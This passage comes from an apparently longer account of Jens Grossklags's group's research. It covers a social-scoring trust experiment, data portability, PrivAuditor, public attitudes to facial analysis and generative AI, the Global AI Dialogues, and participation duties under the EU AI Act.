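If the first player sent all 10 units, the second received 20 and had 30 in total. Returning 15 left both with 15, which the experimenters defined as fair. A second player who returned nothing lost about 38 of an initial 1,000 points. The deduction was four points for each unit missing from the first third of the amount received, two for each unit missing between a third and a half, and one for each unit missing between a half and the fair amount. The points determined a standing from A to E, which first players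 could look up before deciding how much to send.

The experiment had three conditions. In the baseline, players had no scores and saw only reminders to treat each other fairly. In the opaque condition, they knew their own standing but not the points behind it. In the transparent condition, they also saw their points, the range for each letter, and hints about the penalties.

| Condition | Participants | Average amount sent, out of 10 | Average share returned | Average gap between the highest and lowest earner in a community, per round |
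|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders only | 47 | 6.41 | 52% | 3.97 |
| Opaque score | 50 | 6.41 | 59% | 1.84 |
| Transparent score | 51 | 7.92 | 67% | 1.26 |

The opaque score made second players return more, but first players sent no more than without a score. With the transparent score, both amounts rose and earnings were more equal. Participants also considered the transparent system more effective, more legitimate and fairer in its procedures than the opaque one.

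However, transparency greatly widened the gap in trust between partners with high and low scores. Under the opaque score, players sent a partner with a C about 3.5 units less than a partner with an A, after allowing for the players' earlier experiences and personal characteristics. Under the transparent score, the gap was 6.7 units, and partners with a C lost most of the other players' trust. Loefflad and colleagues suggest that people who understood the score felt more confident in judging others. Fewer people were affected under the transparent score, because most players finished with an A.

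The evidence is weaker than 148 participants might suggest, because there were only 39 communities and one generous or selfish player can affect the other three in a community. The transparent communities also appear to have played fewer rounds, up to about 18, while some opaque ones played about 35. The rules describe only ways of losing points, so players in the longer games had more time to lose them. This could explain part of the difference in final standings, though it less obviously explains the difference in how players treated partners with the same letter.

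The experiment also differs greatly from life in China. The Munich participants had volunteered, could lose only what they might have earned in a game, and could leave at any time, whereas people on a Chinese blacklist did not choose to be there and may be unable to board a train. The provincial lists have no scores, so the closest real counterpart is a city score, which resembles the opaque condition more than the transparent one because its weights are undisclosed. The experiment can support the narrower conclusion that explaining a score may make a system work better and seem fairer while making people harsher towards those with the lowest scores.

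That point also matters for the EU AI Act of 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the act bans social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, particularly when the data come from unrelated parts of a person's life or the treatment is disproportionate to the conduct. In the experiment, players used the score in the same activity that produced it, and those with low scores still faced strong discrimination. Loefflad and colleagues call for tighter regulation. In a companion experiment, Loefflad and Grossklags (2024) studied a system that carried a score over into an unrelated context, and found that people's attitudes to social scoring depended heavily on whether they had received a good or bad outcome.

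In *Social Control in the Digital Transformation of Society*, Chen and Grossklags (2022) examined how the public understands China's social credit system and the "Lao Lai" label. Loefflad, in *Automated Decision-Making Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, describes a project that combines laboratory experiments with surveys about the system. In a survey by the political scientist Genia Kostka, about 80% of some 2,200 Chinese respondents viewed social credit positively, but Engelmann and colleagues caution that internet surveillance makes such answers hard to trust. Chinese data protection laws have also made fieldwork harder, especially for foreign researchers.

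In a 2025 article in the journal *Digital Society*, Chen, Kristina Bogner and Grossklags compared the Social Credit System with nudging, which steers people by how choices are presented while leaving them free to choose otherwise. A travel ban is not a nudge, because it takes a choice away, but an honorary title with no material benefit is closer to one.

### Secure code, data portability and language models

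Grossklags had already worked on nudges for programmers, who often copy code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow without knowing whether it is secure. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!* (2019), Felix Fischer, Grossklags and nine colleagues used deep learning to steer programmers towards examples with stronger cryptography. Fischer and Grossklags later studied how Google's search results, and security measures on the code-sharing site GitHub, affect the code that programmers use.

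With Emmanuel Syrmoudis and others, Grossklags has studied data portability, the right under Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to take personal data from one online service to another. In a 2021 paper, they examined how well the right worked in practice, and a 2024 paper covered companies' practices over time. The project also included a representative population survey of what users want from data transfers, according to bidt, and research on whether services erase data when users ask.

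Language models can leak personal data too, because they may memorise parts of the text used to train them. *PrivAuditor* (2024), by Derui Zhu, Grossklags and five colleagues, is a benchmark for comparing how much different methods of adapting a model to a new task expose the data used to adapt it. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, selected it as a spotlight paper. Its 2024 measurements are of little use for judging current models, but organisations that adapt a model with customer or patient records still have to check for the same kind of leak.

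## Public views of AI and the EU AI Act, 2019–2026

Since 2019 Grossklags and his colleagues have also studied what the public wants from AI and whether European law gives companies a reason to find out. They have mainly studied facial analysis AI, which infers traits such as age, emotion or trustworthiness from a picture of a face, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. These joint studies cover particular uses of AI. They do not address alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or the risk of losing control of advanced AI, so they do not show what Grossklags himself thinks about either.

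### What a face can show

Some scholars had called for a "right to reasonable inferences" in European data protection law, to protect people from conclusions that invade their privacy, damage their reputation and are hard to check. In *Setting the Stage*, Engelmann and Grossklags (2019) asked what "reasonable" should mean when the only evidence is a portrait. They proposed that an inference is reasonable if the inferred belief is proportional to what the portrait shows.

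They uploaded two portraits to a public demonstration of Clarifai, an image-recognition program, and examined the labels it returned. "Woman" and "portrait" were reasonable and correct. "Smile" was wrong, because the man in the picture was not smiling, but still reasonable, because a portrait can show a smile. They considered "intelligence" for the woman and "crazy" for the man unreasonable, because no number of portraits could confirm or refute either label. The woman's portrait came from a website that generates faces of people who do not exist.

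Engelmann and Grossklags called an inference first-order if it can be read directly from the picture, and second-order if it combines such observations into a new claim about the person. Detecting glasses is first-order, while deducing intelligence from the glasses and the distance between the eyes is second-order. Their test addresses only whether the evidence supports an inference, not whether an employer should use it. They noted that even a well-founded label, such as gender, can lead to discrimination.

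In *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (2022), Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues put both questions to 3,745 workers on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Grossklags had helped test security advice in 2010. They chose it partly because its workers label many of the pictures used to train such software. Half of the participants read about an advertising company that analysed social media users' portraits to choose product advertisements. The other half read about an employer that analysed application photos, along with other assessments, to judge whether candidates suited a job.

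Participants rated eight inferences on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree) and gave a reason for each rating. Four inferences were about visible features (gender, skin colour, emotional expression and glasses), and four were about character traits (intelligence, trustworthiness, assertiveness and likability). Participants were more willing to accept inferences about all four visible features in advertising than in hiring. Skin colour, for example, scored 2.88 for advertising and 4.19 for hiring. Participants rejected inferences about character traits in both uses. Likability, for example, scored 5.04 for advertising and 5.16 for hiring.

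The hiring score for skin colour is close to the neutral point of 4, so the participants as a group were divided or indifferent rather than firmly opposed. The team also varied the wording of the question, asking some participants whether an inference was "fair" and others whether it was "reasonable", "responsible" or one of three similar words, with or without a dictionary definition, and found no meaningful difference in the answers.

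The team defined categories by reading a sample of the reasons, then trained a language model to sort all 29,760. People argued either from the evidence or from the consequences. Among objections to inferring character, 72% in advertising and 75% in hiring were that AI cannot tell such things from a face. But among objections to inferring visible features in hiring, 51% were that the feature is irrelevant to the job, 21% concerned harm such as discrimination, and only 15% were doubts about the evidence.

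A minority accepted inferences about character in hiring. Of the reasons they gave, 55% were that the trait mattered for the job, and only 22% were that AI could detect it. Some people will therefore accept an inference because it would be useful, which is not a valid justification under the 2019 test. Public opinion cannot replace such a test, because a trait can matter to an employer without being visible in a photograph.

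The participants, who all came from a single online marketplace, judged hypothetical cases without seeing a portrait, so the results show what they thought in principle. In *AI-competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI* (2022), Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues found that people's competence in AI did not affect their ratings but did affect the reasons they gave. This makes it harder to dismiss the public's objections as ignorance of the technology.

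The objections may also be specific to one culture. *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the research by comparing Argentina, Kenya, Japan and the United States. The team recruited roughly 4,000 people from urban areas, so even this wider sample provides little evidence about rural populations.

### The Global AI Dialogues

In 2024, Michel Hohendanner and Chiara Ullstein of the Chair of Cyber Trust started the Global AI Dialogues, a series of meetings on generative AI or on facial processing, which includes facial recognition. They had already surveyed 1,070 laypeople about AI and asked 61 policymakers and advisers what they wanted to learn from the public. Because surveys mostly record first reactions, Hohendanner and Ullstein wanted to find out what people think after learning about a technology and discussing it with others.

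*Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the meetings on generative AI in Nigeria, Japan and Germany in July and August 2024. Further meetings followed in India, Mexico and Bolivia. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags) reports a total of 284 participants in six countries for both technologies, while the longer study reports 288.

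Participants received information about the technology one to two weeks before their meeting. There, they heard short talks and split into groups of about four to seven, each with a trained facilitator. Every group first used free AI tools to write and illustrate a greeting card for participants in other countries, so that everyone had tried the technology. They then read summaries of local news reports, including some about failed projects, and chose to discuss education, public services, or arts and culture.

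All five Nigerian groups chose education, where the question was what would happen if personal AI learning companions became standard. Participants wrote the direct consequences on sticky notes and placed them in a ring around the question, then put the consequences of those in a second ring, and so on for four rings. When ideas slowed, the facilitator handed out cards with examples of risks from existing systems. Participants voted for the consequences most worth discussing and rated how likely and how serious they were.

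Each group then agreed on an aim and mapped the people and institutions around it. They used the worksheet to identify who would benefit, who was responsible, what would motivate them, which measures would help, what could stand in the way and who might be harmed. Nigerian participants listed students and teachers as beneficiaries, and booksellers and people without internet access among those who might lose out. They suggested measures such as an AI unit in the Ministry of Education to help draft rules for schools. Finally, the groups described a future in which they had achieved their aim and worked backwards to the measures that would lead to it.

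The table compares the three countries. The demands come from the group discussions, and the percentages come from individual surveys taken at the end of the day.

| | Nigeria | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| Length of meeting | 6 hours | 3.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Demands to companies | Tools that are easy to learn and work on low-data connections | No monopoly on information; workshops where laypeople learn from experts | Privacy protection and informed consent |
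| Demands to government | Develop national AI tools | Guidelines on teaching about AI; access to devices for everyone | Binding regulation; help for public institutions that adopt AI |
| Want binding and voluntary rules combined | 48% | 73% | 68% |
| Most trusted to make AI safe | AI companies (72%) | An international institute run by experts (70%) | An international institute run by experts (74%) |

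Each participant in Japan and Germany accounts for more than four percentage points, so the difference between 73% and 68% is about one person. In Nigeria, another 48% of participants wanted binding rules alone, yet 93% trusted their government very little or not at all. Their confidence in AI companies may partly reflect distrust of the authorities that would write and enforce those rules.

Groups in all three countries asked for accessible AI, but they used the word for different problems. In Nigeria it meant affordable tools and reliable connections, while Japanese participants were more concerned that people without digital skills would fall behind.

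These participants were volunteers whom the organisers recruited through local communities and selected for a mix of gender, age and knowledge of AI. In Japan and Germany, 38 of the 46 participants had a university degree. Hohendanner and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was rather educated and do not claim that it represents any city or country. They see the dialogues as a way to add laypeople's experience and local knowledge to a debate mainly among experts. They also turned the groups' proposals into recommendations for companies, governments and others.

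This defence works well for the demands but less well for the percentages. One person with a poor connection can point out that an AI tutor uses too much data, and a developer can act on that without knowing how many others have the same problem. Between 96% and 100% of participants thought generative AI could be part of a desirable future, but people who dislike AI may be less willing to spend a day discussing it. The starting questions also assumed that the technology was already in use, although the worksheets told groups they could leave it out of the future they wanted.

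The finding that people want regulation has better support. Ullstein and colleagues report that, across the six countries, 93% of those who discussed generative AI and 96% of those who discussed facial processing wanted legally binding rules, some of them in combination with voluntary ones. Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, who do not belong to Grossklags's group, asked 1,421 laypeople about 48 AI systems in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (2026). Participants saw a moderate risk in all 48 and wanted them all regulated, but not banned outright.

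In the meetings on facial processing, participants emphasised public safety and convenience despite the risks they identified. Those in India and Germany were more critical than those in Bolivia, Nigeria and Japan. These views sound more favourable than those in the 2022 survey, but the meetings covered uses such as policing, where software may identify a suspect, whereas the survey asked about software that guesses at a person's character.

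### Participation in the EU AI Act

The dialogues are an example of participatory AI, which involves users and affected people in the design, testing and use of AI systems. The EU AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk of a system's use, could have required companies to do something similar. Its main technical and organisational duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Some fall on providers, who develop the systems, and others on deployers, who use them.

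EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for a law but are not binding. In *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* (2025), Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues compared the act's recitals with its binding articles. They searched for 15 terms, such as "stakeholder", "affected" and "consult", and found at least one in 101 of the 180 recitals. Only 12 of these described some form of participation between companies and the people who use their systems or are affected by them, since a word like "human" can appear in many other contexts. The team checked the other 79 recitals by hand and found no more.

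Eight of the 12 were about informing people and five were about consulting or involving them, including one that did both. The articles mostly contain matching duties to inform. Article 50 requires companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, and Article 26 requires employers to tell workers when they will be subject to a high-risk system. The articles contain much less about consultation.

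| Subject | Suggestion in the recital | Related article |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Providers should involve experts and external stakeholders when relevant (Recital 65) | Article 9 does not mention participation |
| Assessing effects on fundamental rights | Deployers could involve relevant stakeholders (Recital 96) | Article 27 does not mention participation |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | Stakeholders should participate as appropriate (Recital 165) | Article 95 suggests participation, but the codes are voluntary |

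A company can therefore decide which risks to job applicants are acceptable without consulting any applicants. Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that has to assess the effects of its data processing must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". Some deployers of high-risk systems have to carry out this assessment, so data protection law may require them to consult people even though the AI Act does not.

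Ullstein and colleagues call the act a missed opportunity. They looked for duties in it that a company could fulfil better with outside help, and found 29 relevant passages in five groups: risk management, data and data governance, information provision, resilience testing, and impact assessment.

Information provision includes the duty in Article 14 to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. A provider's engineers may not know whether a user would understand a recommendation well enough to reject it. To show how users could help, the team describes an earlier project by other researchers with the non-profit 412 Food Rescue. The researchers built an algorithm to help staff decide which organisation should receive a food donation. In one-hour sessions, they walked staff, donors, recipients and volunteers through the screen that explained the algorithm's recommendations and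 interviewed them about it.

The sessions gave all sides a say in a trade-off between fairness and efficiency. For example, a nearby recipient may be quicker to reach than one who needs the food more. The provider of a hiring tool could hold similar sessions with recruiters and include some faulty recommendations to see whether they notice. This would help the provider meet its duty under Article 14, but applicants would still have no say. Ullstein and colleagues list only the people who oversee the system as participants for this duty. Applicants would have more influence in risk management or impact assessment, where the researchers include affected people and their representatives.

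The team's example of resilience testing resembles the bug bounties Grossklags had studied at Penn State. The AI company Anthropic recruited 405 people through HackerOne to attack a model's safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a method that defeated all of them. Ullstein and colleagues question whether this is participation or merely outsourced technical work. The testers could report weaknesses, but nothing in the example suggests that they could influence the model's purpose.

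Companies also have a financial reason to avoid consultation. The food project's paid, in-person sessions took considerable resources. A company pays for such sessions, but much of the benefit goes to the people a better system treats more fairly. This is the externality Grossklags studied in his early work on security, and it suggests that few companies will consult widely if the law leaves the choice to them. Researchers and civil society groups cannot easily make up for this, because the act gives them no access to the technical documentation companies must prepare. The team recommends adding stronger incentives for participation to the European technical standards that will support compliance with the act.

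The researchers acknowledge that the analysis depends on their reading of the law. It also leaves out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models and the public consultations through which the EU develops its codes and guidelines. It is easy to verify that Articles 9 and 27 contain no duty to consult, but the 29 opportunities are a matter of judgement.

### Small firms and the law

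Smaller companies may struggle to work out what the act already requires. The Technical University of Munich lists *Uncertainty as a Primary Barrier for Trustworthy AI Under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 paper by Simon Jarvers, Ullstein and Grossklags on the perspectives of small and medium-sized German firms.

In *Engaged AI Governance*, which Grossklags did not co-author, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) tried to turn the EU AI Act into practical tasks at an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. They condensed the relevant parts of the act into 14 requirements. The developers compared these with their existing work, suggested ways to meet them and chose which to tackle first. The company had no high-risk products but wanted to prepare for future duties. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, which gave the researchers unusual access but made them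 less independent.

The developers already met some requirements, and others matched improvements they wanted to make anyway. They prioritized requirements that helped users or their own work, and saw those meant for outside verification as box-ticking. Developers could treat a legal duty to consult the public the same way if they do not see how the answers would improve their product.
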